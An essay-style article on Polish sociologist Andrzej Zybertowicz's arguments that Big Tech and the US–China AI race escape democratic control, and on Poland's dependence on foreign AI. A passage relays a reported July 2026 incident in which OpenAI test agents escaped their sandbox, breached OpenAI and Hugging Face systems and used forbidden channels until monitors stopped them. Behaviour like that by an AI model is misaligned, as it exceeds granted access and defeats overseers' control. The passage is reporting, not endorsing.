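# Andrzej Zybertowicz on Big Tech, the AI race and state sovereignty

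## Zybertowicz's career and writings on technology

Andrzej Zybertowicz, a Polish sociologist who has advised a prime minister and two presidents, argues that power over how people live is passing from elected governments to a few large technology companies and to the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. He says the same technology has spoiled the information people rely on, so that societies can no longer work out what is happening to them and correct it. He has developed this argument in books, interviews and newspaper columns since 2015, and he expects things to go badly.

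*Big Tech* here means the few very large companies, mostly American, that own the main digital platforms, cloud services and AI models. The *AI race* is the competition among companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI first. *Infosphere*, a word Zybertowicz uses often, means the whole information environment in which people form beliefs and make public decisions. It includes school lessons, evening news bulletins and TikTok feeds, and a change in what people see on TikTok can alter how they take a school lesson.

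*Digital sovereignty* is a political community's ability to make and enforce its own decisions about the digital technology it depends on. A country can have plenty of modern technology but little digital sovereignty if foreign firms own the systems its offices run on. Others share Zybertowicz's worry about this. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Unijny odwrót od Google’a, Microsoftu czy Amazona* (2026), the European Commission has proposed a package to make the EU less dependent on outside suppliers of AI, cloud services and data infrastructure.

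### Academic career and advisory posts

Most of the dates for Zybertowicz's career come from two conference profiles, Cybersec Forum's *Andrzej Zybertowicz* and Warsaw Security Forum's *Andrzej Zybertowicz*. He studied history in Toruń and Poznań and joined Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń in 1977. He received a doctorate in the methodology of history in 1985 and a habilitation, a higher Polish degree, in sociology in 1997. He directed the university's Institute of Sociology from 1998 to 2006. Methodology of history is the study of how historians come to know things and how they go wrong. This background is relevant to his criticism of digital technology, which is primarily about knowledge.

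Zybertowicz began working for the government in 2006 as an expert for the commission that vetted officers of the military intelligence service. From July to November 2007 he was chief security adviser to Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński. In January 2008 he became state security adviser to Jarosław's twin brother, President Lech Kaczyński, and in 2009 and 2010 he headed the energy security team in the president's chancellery. He later served President Andrzej Duda as an unpaid "social adviser". He held that post soon after the 2015 elections and still held it in September 2024, according to *prof. Andrzej Zybertowicz*, the news site Dziennik.pl's running list of stories about him.

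The politicians he advised all come from Law and Justice (PiS), Poland's main national-conservative party. Duda was its candidate in 2015 and, according to EPFL's *Andrzej Duda*, gave up his party membership while president-elect. The outlets that publish Zybertowicz are also conservative. *Sieci*, which carries the recent columns, is a right-wing weekly sympathetic to PiS, *Teologia Polityczna* is Catholic, and Nowa Konfederacja published the 2022 book.

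Zybertowicz's ideas are harder to place politically. In *Im mądrzej, tym głupiej*, a review of his first book on technology, Magala (2016) puts him close to the Frankfurt School, the left-wing German critics of the Enlightenment. Magala also notes that Zybertowicz approvingly cites David Graeber, an Occupy Wall Street activist.

### Hidden power as a starting point

Zybertowicz was a target of the communist secret police before he studied secret power. The Institute of National Remembrance (Instytut Pamięci Narodowej), which keeps the secret police files, has a long entry on him, *Dane osoby z katalogu osób "rozpracowywanych"*. He was born in Bydgoszcz in September 1954, and by 1980 an informer was reporting on his part in discussions at a student chaplaincy in Toruń. In July 1982, under martial law, the authorities arrested him for producing and distributing underground papers of the Solidarity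 trade union. A military court replaced detention with police supervision that September because of his health, and closed the case under an amnesty in August 1983. The police also suspected him of writing a brochure called *Mały Konspirator* ("The Little Conspirator"). In January 1990 they destroyed several of their files on him.

The research that followed stayed on similar ground. He wrote on intelligence services, became head of a university department for the study of group interests in 2004, and set up a postgraduate programme in the sociology of internal security in 2006. One of his earlier books is *III RP: Kulisy systemu* (roughly "The Third Republic: Behind the Scenes of the System"). The Third Republic is the Polish state since 1989.

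In *Wspólnota narodowa a wartości ogólne*, an interview from soon after the 2015 elections, Zybertowicz told Jurkowlaniec that the lobbyists of foreign firms had wound themselves around the Polish administration, often through Poles who worked as their local representatives. His example was an audit for which the state pays a famous foreign company a million zloty when a Polish firm would charge 50,000. He gave no source for the figures, which are best read as an illustration. He also said that a scattered crowd without deeper shared values is easier to manipulate and rule, which suits large corporations, banks, oligarchs and media conglomerates.

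Both points return in Zybertowicz's writing on technology, where Big Tech's lobbying in the EU and the United States takes the place of the foreign lobbyist, and people isolated from one another in their social media feeds take the place of the scattered crowd. He made one link to technology himself in the same interview, saying that nations need new ways of organising their relations as digitisation and automation deepen, and he referred the reader to his newly published book on the subject.

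Sociologists who study hidden power can always explain missing evidence as good concealment, which is an obvious weakness of the approach. Zybertowicz's argument about technology is less open to this objection than his earlier work, because much of what he describes happens in public, including feeds that favour whatever holds attention, heavy spending on lobbying, and two governments' stated aim of winning the AI race.

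### From neuroscience to AI

*Samobójstwo Oświecenia?* ("The Suicide of the Enlightenment?"), published in 2015, is a 522-page book that Zybertowicz wrote with Maciej Gurtowski, Katarzyna Tamborska, Mateusz Trawiński and Jan Waszewski. According to its subtitle, it is about how neuroscience and new technologies "devastate the human world". The book criticizes the Enlightenment belief that more knowledge always makes people better off. Early in the book, Zybertowicz warns of a process that in its milder form could take away people's ability to understand their own fate, and in its extreme form could destroy humanity. The "suicide" in the title is the milder form, in which tools produced by reason would disable reason itself.

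The book begins with neuroscience. Waszewski and Zybertowicz fear that brain research, combined with marketing, could let companies program artificial needs into large populations and control people by satisfying those needs. Gurtowski takes a different view in another chapter, advising sociologists to accept the advance of neuroscience and use it. Magala, who had attended doctoral classes with Zybertowicz in Poznań, finds the later chapter on automation and the digital revolution more serious. In it, Zybertowicz calls the networked computer the first tool more powerful than its user, and asks whether some kinds of thinking or interaction between people are so central to being human that nobody should automate them. Other chapters cover surveillance, the American documents that WikiLeaks released, and the future of power, with Google as the chief example. The book also defends religion as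 necessary for a society to keep its moral bearings. Magala's account of the book does not mention a technological race between the United States and China.

In a later interview with Domarecki, *Ideologia liberalna wpadła w pułapkę utopijności*, Zybertowicz said that technology had become an almost independent being whose movement escapes human understanding and control. He called for a technological moratorium, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in new technology, and for areas of life purposely cut off from the network. He repeated the call for a moratorium in the Italian daily *La Repubblica* in June 2020, comparing the world to a car speeding along a winding road. Dziennik.pl gives the headline as a message to supporters of the Enlightenment that they had lost. In both interviews, he described the threat as the speed and spread of technology in general.

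*Cyber kontra real* ("Cyber versus Real"), published in 2022, is a 344-page conversation between Zybertowicz and Jarema Piekutowski, a sociologist who takes the part of a moderate techno-enthusiast. Zybertowicz uses "techno-enthusiast" for people who promote new technology without weighing its social costs, so "moderate" softens the label. Neuroscience is no longer in the foreground. Teologia Polityczna describes the book's readers as living in a world where they unknowingly work around the clock for technology firms by handing over their data, AI replaces human labour, and lies and nonsense poison the infosphere.

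The 2022 book added the state as a victim. The conversation covers how a poisoned infosphere harms Poland and other countries, and how Vladimir Putin fights the West with information. These subjects reflect Zybertowicz's role as a security adviser. On BookBeat, *Cyber kontra real* carries an endorsement from Brigadier General Karol Molenda, who calls cyberspace a battlefield where peace, crisis and war run together. Another blurb is from Zybertowicz's son Jan, then finishing school, who found the book generally fine but thought his father did not understand everything. The book casts Zybertowicz as a technosceptic, but Rosińska, in *Wojna, której nie widać*, thinks he only appears to be one.

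AI was one of several themes in Zybertowicz's work in 2022 and had become the main one by mid-2024. By then he had given a talk on AI as a catastrophe. A self-described techno-optimist replied in *AI*, a post on Element's company blog, and Zybertowicz answered in early June. That year he also published *AI Eksploracja* ("AI Exploration"), a book in which he answers questions from Katarzyna Zybertowicz. Judging by the dates, the likely cause of this shift was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

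Zybertowicz uses "AI" broadly, so it is less clear how much really changed. Wójcik-Brzezińska (2025) reports in *Prof. Zybertowicz w Skierniewicach* that, in a lecture on 12 March 2025 in Skierniewice, a town in central Poland, he described three ways AI acts on the world. These were ChatGPT and similar language models, the smartphone as people's window on the world, and the algorithms that run social media in the background. Only the language models were new, since he had been writing about the rest for a decade under the names of digitisation and automation.

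In the lecture, Zybertowicz gave examples of the damage, including scientists who publish more papers but make fewer breakthroughs, sensational posts that crowd out sober ones, and children whose attention is taken up by TikTok. He said that AI was progress in technology but not for civilisation, and that the digital revolution as a whole had done more harm than good. He also wanted an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and cited Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, in support. The local newspaper's report is not fully reliable on his exact words. It garbles the titles of two of his books, and an editor added a note that Hassabis is not a Nobel laureate, although he had shared the chemistry prize five months earlier.

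Zybertowicz's fullest short statement of the position is his essay *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii*, in the 500th issue of *Teologia Polityczna*'s weekly. The essay is undated, but its scenarios start in 2025, so it probably dates from about the same time as the lecture. He writes that information technologies have degraded the infosphere so far that civilisation has lost the ability to recognise and solve its own problems. In 2015 he had warned that people might lose their understanding of what was happening to them. In the essay he treats the loss as a fact, at least for institutions, but allows that a few individuals can still sketch a diagnosis.

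In the essay, Zybertowicz argues that three forces are pushing humanity down a road to nowhere: the excessive influence of Big Tech, geopolitical rivalry such as the digital race between the United States and China, and an "epidemic" of techno-enthusiasm that serves Silicon Valley billionaires. He writes that AI was supposed to solve humanity's hardest problems but may instead multiply all the others, partly because nobody knows how to stop the digital arms race.

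He then sketches three futures up to 2100. He gives a hard road to human wellbeing a probability of about 3 per cent, and an authoritarianism run through digital systems and AI, with booms in some regions and collapse in others, about 60 per cent. In the third future, uncontrolled AI destroys humanity or leaves it no longer recognisably human. He declines to put a number on this outcome but thinks it much more likely than the first. If the three futures cover all the possibilities, its probability is about 37 per cent.

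These figures are of little use as forecasts and are better taken as a measure of Zybertowicz's alarm. He calls them subjective himself. In the interview Wójcik-Brzezińska printed with the lecture report, he put the chance of getting through the present phase of AI without catastrophe at one in a thousand. The essay's 3 per cent is thirty times higher, even if he counts digital authoritarianism as a catastrophe.

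In Zybertowicz's good scenario, people come to their senses only after shocks with millions of victims, because rational argument cannot break through the disinformation, lobbying and polarisation. This belief is in some tension with his work as a columnist. His authoritarian scenario returns to the old question of who rules from the shadows, with AI as a new possible answer. By the end, nobody knows any longer whether wicked oligarchs are in charge or AI models fighting each other behind the scenes.

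Zybertowicz made the same case in his *Sieci* column of 6 September 2026, *Wszyscy głupi jesteśmy!* ("We Are All Stupid!") (Zybertowicz, 2026). He sets aside the ignorance that philosophers have always written about and asks what the internet has done to people's understanding of the world and themselves, and what AI is now doing to it. He claims that the more information people take in online in fragments, a form TikTok has mastered, the less they understand. He traces the problem to media "fraudulently" called social, which leave people less time for others, for nature and for their own minds.

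Three weeks later, Zybertowicz turned to the AI race in *Cyfrowa dżuma* ("Digital Plague"), a column written with Katarzyna Zybertowicz (Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz, 2026). She is probably the sociologist of that name in the Polish Economic Institute's *Katarzyna Zybertowicz*, a Toruń graduate who studies Polish companies. The column starts from Barbara Tuchman's history of the fourteenth century and its account of the Black Death, which killed a third of the people living between India and Iceland. They find the likeness to a shock from poorly controlled AI intriguing, and say that the greatest threat is a technological race without sufficient safeguards, a point they mean to repeat until everyone is bored with it. The comparison fails in one respect, given in one of the column's headlines, which is that AI is a human product. Companies and governments decide every year how fast to build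 it, a kind of control nobody had over the plague in 1348.

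## The argument that Big Tech and the AI race escape democratic control

Zybertowicz thinks voters can no longer make companies and governments choose a different pace for building AI. In a passage of the 2015 book that Magala quotes, he wrote that democracy was in crisis, and that the core of the crisis might be that "the people" could not control "the elites". His reasons are spread across two books, an essay and several columns. Put in order, they start with the data companies collect about people and end with an AI race that nobody can leave.

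### From user data to a race

Behavioural surplus is data about users beyond what a service needs to run, which a company keeps and uses to predict or influence behaviour. A navigation app, for example, needs a driver's current location but not a record of where the driver sleeps, shops and goes to church. According to Rosińska, *Cyber kontra real* treats this surplus as a new kind of inequality, which companies disguise with slogans about the common good. A small group understands and controls the technology, and everyone else uses it without knowing how it works. Rosińska compares the small group to people behind a one-way mirror, and asks whether a society they can manage so easily is still a democracy. The term "behavioural surplus" comes from Shoshana Zuboff, whose work the book cites often. In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff describes a rapidly widening gap between what people can learn and what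 others can learn about them.

All this concerns companies and citizens, so the claim that companies know more about citizens than governments do is an inference. It is truer of some governments than of others. Tax offices, for example, have information that TikTok does not. In China, according to Singh and Reuel (2025) in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, surveillance systems that use AI models from the company DeepSeek report directly to the security services.

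Zybertowicz's next claims concern the infosphere, and most of the rest of his argument depends on them. In his essay for *Teologia Polityczna*, he writes that digital tools were supposed to improve communication, speed up science and ease social tensions, but have structurally done the opposite. He thinks the damage to people's thinking matters most, because people who think badly cannot diagnose their other problems. He calls the digital revolution the first great upheaval in history that actively makes it harder for people to see what it is.

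According to the 2022 book, platforms earn more the longer people look at a screen, so their algorithms give brutal messages a wider reach. In his gravest example, Zybertowicz says the West failed to stop Putin in Ukraine partly because individuals who saw the situation clearly could not build a consensus in a poisoned infosphere. Rosińska also mentions his stories of politicians so overloaded by the internet that they cannot take in what experts tell them. Democracies correct their mistakes when enough people notice a harm, agree on its cause and vote accordingly. If Zybertowicz is right, digital platforms cause harm and also make it harder to correct.

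Zybertowicz says that the people who make the technology think in tunnels, designing for a narrow purpose and ignoring the effects on everything else. Rosińska adds that the makers of AI increasingly lack full control over it, and asks how they could take responsibility for it. The economist Growiec (2025) goes further in *Najlepszy z możliwych światów*, saying that nobody understands exactly what happens inside today's neural networks or can control it.

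The conclusion that nobody can answer for these systems does not follow from Rosińska's question alone. The law often holds people liable for harm done by things they do not fully control, such as dogs and chemical plants, and a parliament could treat AI companies the same way. Zybertowicz needs to explain why parliaments will not do so, and his explanation is the AI race.

In the essay, Zybertowicz writes that nobody knows how to stop the digital arms race, and in his darker scenarios Big Tech blocks regulation while rivalry between states drives development. The usual explanation for such a race is that each player would prefer to slow down but fears that the others, above all China, would not. Zybertowicz does not say this in the essay, so it is also an inference, though a natural one. The events of September 2026 fit this explanation well. *Giganci AI przestraszyli się i chcą zwolnić*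 (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that the AI industry suddenly began to talk about slowing down, and that Donald Trump replied that the United States must keep its lead over China. PISM, the Polish Institute of International Affairs, likewise finds that the Trump administration treats AI development as a race.

### The race, the plague and the lobbyists

*Cyfrowa dżuma* came out twelve days after that report. One of its headlines describes a world of global interests and games in which anything is allowed. Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz rank a race without sufficient safeguards above every other threat, which fits the rest of the argument. A society with enough time could limit data collection, repair its infosphere and test AI systems before release, but a race takes that time away. The wording is milder than Andrzej Zybertowicz's calls for a moratorium, since it leaves room for a race with safeguards.

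The two columnists praise Tuchman's book on the fourteenth century partly as a study of how societies react to crises, and the plague analogy is useful for thinking about such reactions. Europeans in 1348 did not know what was killing them, and many blamed the Jews and massacred them, which added a second disaster to the first. Zybertowicz fears that a society whose infosphere has decayed would misread a crisis in a similar way. But the plague's death toll is not evidence that AI will cause a shock of that size. The human origin of AI is also less reassuring than it looks, because people can profit from AI and lobby for it.

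The race has given AI companies' lobbyists one of their best arguments. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) documents how technology companies and national security figures used talk of a race with China to resist regulation of American firms. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. He had prepared to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook warned that a set of antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former defence officials signed a similar letter, and Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations that Big Tech funded or had links with. The US Chamber of Commerce also cited the race in opposing a federal privacy bill.

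AI Now adds that this talk gets China wrong, because Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own tech giants, Alibaba and Tencent, and writing data protection rules. AI Now Institute's *China in Global Tech Discourse* says that its researchers take clear positions in favour of regulating or banning some technologies, so the institute is not a neutral observer. In AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Enters the War Business*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls the companies' patriotic language a cover for concentrating more power and funding. But the lobbying examples are on the public record and are good evidence that companies have used the race to avoid rules.

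They give less support to Zybertowicz's account of the race itself. If companies talk about China in order to escape regulation, competition constrains them less than they claim, and a determined government could regulate them anyway. In the essay, Zybertowicz lists Big Tech's influence and the US–China rivalry as separate forces. He comes closest to AI Now's point when he predicts that the United States and others will copy China's digital authoritarianism under the pretext of security. By September 2026 the roles had partly reversed, with company heads asking to slow down and the president making the argument about China.

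### Objections from two reviewers and a mathematician

Magala's review of the 2015 book is mostly friendly, but his main complaint is that it offers too little proof. He questions its fear of programmed needs, which Waszewski and Zybertowicz support mainly with arguments about human solidarity with some animals and the value of moral traditions. He also wants the book to go further in places. He says Google's profiling divides people into gated estates, so that an investor searching the web finds a world of shares to buy and a football fan finds a world of matches and supporters' clubs.

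The best reply to the complaint about proof is in Zybertowicz's later work. By 2022 he was relying on behavioural surplus, for which companies need only records of what people do, not brain science. This is a firmer basis, although a company's ability to predict what people will buy does not show that it can make them want it.

Magala also contrasts Zybertowicz with Matt Ridley, a British science writer. Ridley is delighted that millions of strangers can together produce a computer mouse though none of them knows how to make one from start to finish. Magala considers this faith in progress naive, but Ridley's example is a serious objection to any argument based on the makers' ignorance, since modern life is full of things that nobody understands completely. Zybertowicz had a reply in the 2015 book. Following Whitehead and Hayek, he grants that civilisation advances by letting people rely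 on routines, but he sees a danger in automated processes pushing out those that people used to control consciously.

Unlike a computer mouse, some AI systems have acted on their own. In naTemat.pl's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?*, Marcin Marciniak, a mathematician and dean at the University of Gdańsk, describes an incident from July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got round the limits of their test environment and reached the internet. They breached parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and communicated through forbidden channels. They stopped only after monitoring systems detected them and the security team intervened.

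Marciniak still tells people not to exaggerate. He says that the operators were able to end the test, and that warnings about AI usually appear just as a company announces a new product, so a sceptic should ask whether they are clever marketing. The Interia Biznes column *AI zbyt szybko nabiera mocy. Szefowie firm chcą zmiany zasad gry* raises similar suspicions about the calls to slow down from Elon Musk and from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pointing to image-making and Anthropic's stock market flotation.

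Marciniak was answering his interviewer, Maciej Bąk, who had said that some of the warnings come from the people who build the most advanced systems. Money.pl's *AI planuje przejęcie świata?* (2026) makes the same point. That point does little to dispel the suspicion, because those people have something to sell. Marciniak's own account of the July incident is better evidence against it, since the agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of what OpenAI hoped to sell. Companies also launch models so often now that a warning in almost any month will fall close to a launch. The suspicion hardly applies to Zybertowicz, who sells no models and was giving his warnings years before ChatGPT.

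Zybertowicz may not be hostile to technology itself. Rosińska, who works on disinformation at the state research institute NASK, calls him only apparently a technosceptic. She cites the chapter of *Cyber kontra real* in which he says technology can serve people well thanks to their conscience, which he describes as a small warning device built into the mind. She would rather call him an enthusiast for human beings, and wonders whether he is too enthusiastic about them. His Skierniewice lecture supports her reading. Wójcik-Brzezińska quotes him as saying that AI could be a tool of emancipation, provided people first regain power over the algorithms.

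Zybertowicz's reliance on conscience is odd, because in the same book he says that the digital revolution has degraded people's thinking and, as a result, their morals. He accepts that conscience may be confused or asleep and expects the intuitive right half of the brain to help wake it, but this explains very little. Rosińska criticises the book for offering too little concrete advice and for treating polarisation too simply, as a quarrel between two party camps. She says people now also divide over vaccines, abortion and refugees, and so find enemies inside their own camp. If she is right, the infosphere is in a worse state than Zybertowicz describes.

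### Whether states are losing power

In *Between retreat and return*, Bosoer (2026) asks where authority really lies, a question the political economist Susan Strange raised thirty years earlier in *The Retreat of the State*. Bosoer concedes much to people who worry about Big Tech. Seven of the world's ten most valuable companies are digital, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65 per cent of the global cloud market in 2024. Firms kept unofficial embassies in Brussels and Washington in Strange's day, while states now send diplomats to Silicon Valley, as Denmark began to do in 2017.

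Even so, Bosoer sees no clear sign that the state is retreating. Governments around the world are demanding digital sovereignty because they have noticed how dependent they are. The United States is one of the few exceptions, and she suggests this is because most of the companies are American and close to those in power. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East also show that territory still matters.

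Bosoer herself supplies part of the best reply to her argument. She says that the companies have acquired structural power, meaning they shape the conditions under which others act, and that states differ in their capacity to resist it. A government that demands sovereignty shows that it feels dependent, but it may still be as dependent as before. This is a real concern for a country like Poland that relies on foreign technology.

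Singh and Reuel object to describing the relationship between states and AI companies as a tug-of-war. In their framework, either can strengthen or weaken the other, and they give an example of each case. Meta's platforms weakened the American state when Russian operatives used them to interfere in the 2016 election. DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state by supporting surveillance and censoring what its models say about Tiananmen Square. The second Trump administration has strengthened American companies by repealing Joe Biden's order on AI safety and backing Stargate, a plan to invest up to 500 billion dollars in data centres and other AI infrastructure.

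In the remaining case, the European Union restrains the companies. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms offer a feed that is not personalised, bans advertising targeted at children and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of annual turnover. This is awkward for Zybertowicz, because a civilisation that had lost the ability to recognise its problems could hardly have written such a law. He could reply, drawing on his essay, that lobbying will weaken such laws. Roberts (2024), of the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that Big Tech spent more than 113 million euros on lobbying the EU in 2023. That makes plausible the weaker claim that institutions can still recognise the problem but struggle to act on it.

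Singh and Reuel admit that they have no numerical measure of power, and that a state which governs with a company's technology may come to depend on it. A bigger limitation for judging Zybertowicz's argument is that the power of states is a poor guide to the power of citizens. DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state without giving Chinese citizens more say. Before Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022, the platforms carried dissent that the state wanted to suppress, so citizens gained when a company weakened their government. Strong states are also part of the digital authoritarianism that Zybertowicz considers the most likely future. The evidence that states are keeping their power therefore counts against the claim that Big Tech is replacing them, but not against the claim that voters are losing control of both.

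### Control and legitimate authority

Early in 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out over the conditions for using advanced AI in defence, with surveillance and autonomous weapons among the concerns. Bosoer cites the dispute as a sign that companies may increasingly challenge their own governments. Someone who dislikes mass surveillance might be glad that the company resisted but also ask who gave it the right to decide.

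That question is separate from how much control companies have, though the two are easily confused. Roberts distinguishes them by using "authority" only for legitimate control. Control is the ability to influence a technology and correct its course. It becomes legitimate when the people it affects consent, which they can do in two ways. Input legitimacy, as he calls it, requires that people have a say in decisions, or can at least see how companies make them and hold the companies to account. Output legitimacy requires that the results serve public needs well enough to justify the arrangement.

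His example from the Covid-19 pandemic shows why the difference matters. Apple and Google designed the software that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on their phones, and the design kept health authorities from building central databases of infections. Britain and Germany eventually accepted those terms, while France refused and built its own app. Although no voter had chosen them to make that decision, the two companies had great control over a public health measure and arguably used it to protect privacy.

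Roberts concludes that Big Tech has a high degree of control over AI, very little input legitimacy and doubtful output legitimacy, and he calls the companies "quasi-sovereigns". Users' agreement to the terms of service is a weak basis for legitimacy, because people often click when the alternatives are poor or switching is hard. Some of those affected are never asked, such as people whom the police profile with AI bought from a private firm. Pomorski Thinkletter's *Technodominacja* (2026) describes the click on "I agree" as passive submission to rules that nobody can negotiate. Companies can also appeal to progress. Bończa-Tomaszewski (2026), in *Trzy doktryny cybersuwerenności*, thinks this works on elites in particular, who have absorbed the belief that technological development legitimises itself.

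The companies have a better case on results, since their products have helped in education and health care. Roberts counters with biased hiring systems, the loss of privacy and disinformation that has contributed to ethnic violence. He also concedes that governments can regulate badly, and that clumsy rules may entrench the biggest firms.

Zybertowicz's argument supports the two claims unequally. Behavioural surplus and the companies' hold on the infosphere are evidence that the companies control people, while the makers' weak control over their own systems supports a different complaint, that machines are controlled too little. His case against the companies' legitimacy rests mainly on the damage to people's thinking, because consent means little when people cannot understand what they are agreeing to. But the same people elect governments in the same infosphere, so if the damage is as bad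 as he says, their votes confer less legitimacy too. The good scenario in his essay does not remove this difficulty. In that scenario, citizens' movements put pressure on Big Tech, but it is the "decision-making elites" who are finally persuaded by the new diagnosis to regulate AI.

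## What dependence on foreign AI means for Poland

Zybertowicz usually writes about technology in relation to civilisation as a whole. His essay in *Teologia Polityczna* does not discuss Poland. It comes closest in its authoritarian scenario, where cyberwars cause blackouts in Europe.

Most of what Zybertowicz has said about technology and Poland is in *Cyber kontra real*, which has a chapter on the state. In passages that Rosińska quotes, he says the greatest threat, "not only to Poland", is destabilisation from within, because a good part of the public is losing its common sense. He expects shared norms to collapse, and power to go to whoever organises violence fastest, if the polarisation that Big Tech feeds in Poland and elsewhere goes far enough. In a passage that Krzysztof Kotowicz quotes on miedziowefakty.pl, Zybertowicz says polarised people dehumanise the other side and end up accepting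 inhumane treatment of part of their own nation.

Zybertowicz wants the state to have what he calls narrative security, the ability to effectively influence what groups at home and abroad say about it. Rosińska complains that the book never explains how a state would do this. She would put as much effort into teaching citizens to argue well and manage themselves online as into narrative security. The definition covers groups inside the country, so a government could use it to justify pressuring journalists and the opposition, a problem Rosińska does not raise.

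Zybertowicz thinks the Polish state badly needs reform, but he praises how much it has digitized. He says this surprises Germans, who asked after deadly floods why they had no alerts like those sent by Poland's Government Centre for Security. Many Poles opened their first bank account online. But the more a country does online, the more of its daily life stops when a supplier pulls out.

In his 2025 lecture in Skierniewice, Zybertowicz worried about Polish culture. According to Wójcik-Brzezińska, he borrowed a line from the poet Adam Mickiewicz to ask whether "the song" would survive, and feared that a uniform global digital culture would push out traditional values.

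These statements are about Polish minds and Polish institutions. His clearest remarks on foreign control of the state's own systems are still those he made in 2015 about lobbyists and overpriced audits. He has no known public statement on the American decision of June 2026, Polish AI models or the government's plan to screen technology purchases, so any account of what his argument implies for them is an inference.

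### How much Poland buys abroad

Poland's trade deficit in digital products passed 60 billion złoty in 2025, according to "Cyfrowa racja stanu" ("Digital Reason of State"), a report summarised in Spider's Web's *Wielka chmura, mały rozum. Jak polskie państwo robi autosabotaż* (2026). The report forecasts that by 2030 Poland will spend more on imported technology than on all its imported energy raw materials. Public administration spent at least 7 billion złoty on IT systems in 2024, and Spider's Web complains that the state does not know where the money ends up.

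The Polish Cloud Association (Związek Polska Chmura) commissioned the report from a think tank, Polska Sieć Ekonomii. Polish cloud companies would gain if the state stopped buying from Amazon and Microsoft. Suteniec (2026), in *Dlaczego roczny deficyt cyfrowy Polski przekracza 60 mld zł?*, describes a second report that calls for the same caution, since it comes from a cybersecurity industry cluster and Xopero Software, a Polish company. According to that report, imports make up more than 60 per cent of the value of the Polish IT market, and 30 per cent of the market passes through big distributors whose catalogues lack Polish products. Łukasz Jesis, the head of Xopero, which sells a Polish alternative to Western products, argues in Gazeta Prawna's *Musimy postawić na polskie rozwiązania* (2026) that Poland pays twice, first to train engineers and then to buy the products they build for Western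 firms.

Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who has no product to sell, gives a lower figure. According to Rzeczpospolita's *UE zrywa „cyfrowe łańcuchy”* (2026), he said the deficit had grown from 9 to 45 billion złoty within a few years. The two totals may cover different years or products. Either way, the deficit is large and has grown quickly, but I would not put much weight on the exact number.

A trade deficit is a poor measure of control. It treats spending on a game subscription and on a hospital's database alike, although only the hospital's supplier can cause an emergency. A cheap component can also be one that nobody knows how to replace. The figures do show the limits of public purchasing. Even if all of that 7 billion złoty had gone abroad, it would be only about an eighth of a 60 billion deficit. Private firms and households account for most of the rest, and a rule for ministries does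 not affect them.

### The June 2026 decision on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone outside the United States, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Bitwa o modele Anthropic to czerwony alarm. Czas na cyfrową suwerenność* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees without American citizenship. The government cited export control rules and unspecified security reasons. It reportedly feared that users could bypass the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks, and its main worry was China, according to later reports.

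Anthropic switched the models off. Its managers spent a weekend trying to persuade the administration that Fable 5 was not so powerful, but failed. Rzeczpospolita's *Harasimowicz o cyberpoligonach i zagrożeniu brakiem niezależności Europy* (2026) discussed the cut-off on 18 June, and WirtualneMedia.pl reported on 28 June that users abroad still had no access.

Suppose a Polish ministry had built a helpline on Fable 5 that read citizens' letters, found the relevant rules and drafted replies for officials to sign. Its requests to the model would have started to fail, because the order covered both the ministry and its staff. The ministry could have complained to Anthropic, but Anthropic had not made the decision and could not reverse it. The order also did not single out Poland, so the Polish government had no offence of its own to correct.

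The ministry would then have looked for another model. The order named only the two newest, so an older Anthropic model or a rival's product might have filled the gap. But a replacement would respond differently to the same instructions, so the ministry would have had to test the drafts again before trusting them, and perhaps run a new tender. Meanwhile the letters would have piled up, and officials who had stopped drafting replies a year earlier would have had to start again. Even if access had returned after a few weeks, the service would have failed in the meantime.

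This illustrates Szomburg's (2026) point in *Polska wobec geopolityki siły i technodominacji* that formal sovereignty need not bring operational sovereignty. Poland kept every legal power it had in May, but it would have had no working helpline.

The case fits Zybertowicz's account of the AI race better than his argument that Big Tech can overpower governments. Fear of Chinese attacks helped drive the decision, but it was the US government that overpowered a leading AI company, within days. A country like Poland was exposed because the company had to obey Washington. Piotr Mieczkowski, who chairs the industry group AI Poland, told WirtualneMedia.pl to expect more cases like this. He said the argument a year earlier had been about chip exports and Poland's place in a worse category of buyers, and was now about the models themselves.

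Within weeks, Poland benefited from the same system. On 2 July, Rzeczpospolita's *Polska wychodzi na prowadzenie w „cyber-wyścigu” zbrojeń. Zyskaliśmy nową broń* (2026) reported that the state research institute NASK had gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model open to only a few countries, and was already using it to look for security holes in Polish systems. In *Polska dostanie najnowszą technologię AI. Czy powinniśmy się z tego cieszyć?*, Szułdrzyński (2026) finds the news bittersweet because the model strengthens Poland's defences and confirms its closeness to the United States, but without skills and technology of its own Poland will always depend on other states' decisions.

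### Building and buying at home

Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister responsible for digital affairs, comes from the New Left, politically far from the politicians Zybertowicz advised, but he shares much of Zybertowicz's diagnosis. Gawkowski (2026), in *Suwerenność cyfrowa jako fundament bezpieczeństwa państwa*, warns that a state which cannot enforce its law against global technology companies loses its capacity to act. He defines digital sovereignty as the ability to make and enforce law effectively, which he says requires neither isolation nor self-sufficiency. He wants resilient infrastructure, competent institutions, power to set rules for platforms, and investment in AI, data centres and skilled people. New rules for the national cybersecurity system, one part of this agenda, took effect on 3 April 2026 after almost six years of legislative struggle. A government document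 on gov.pl goes further than his definition by making independence from Big Tech the goal.

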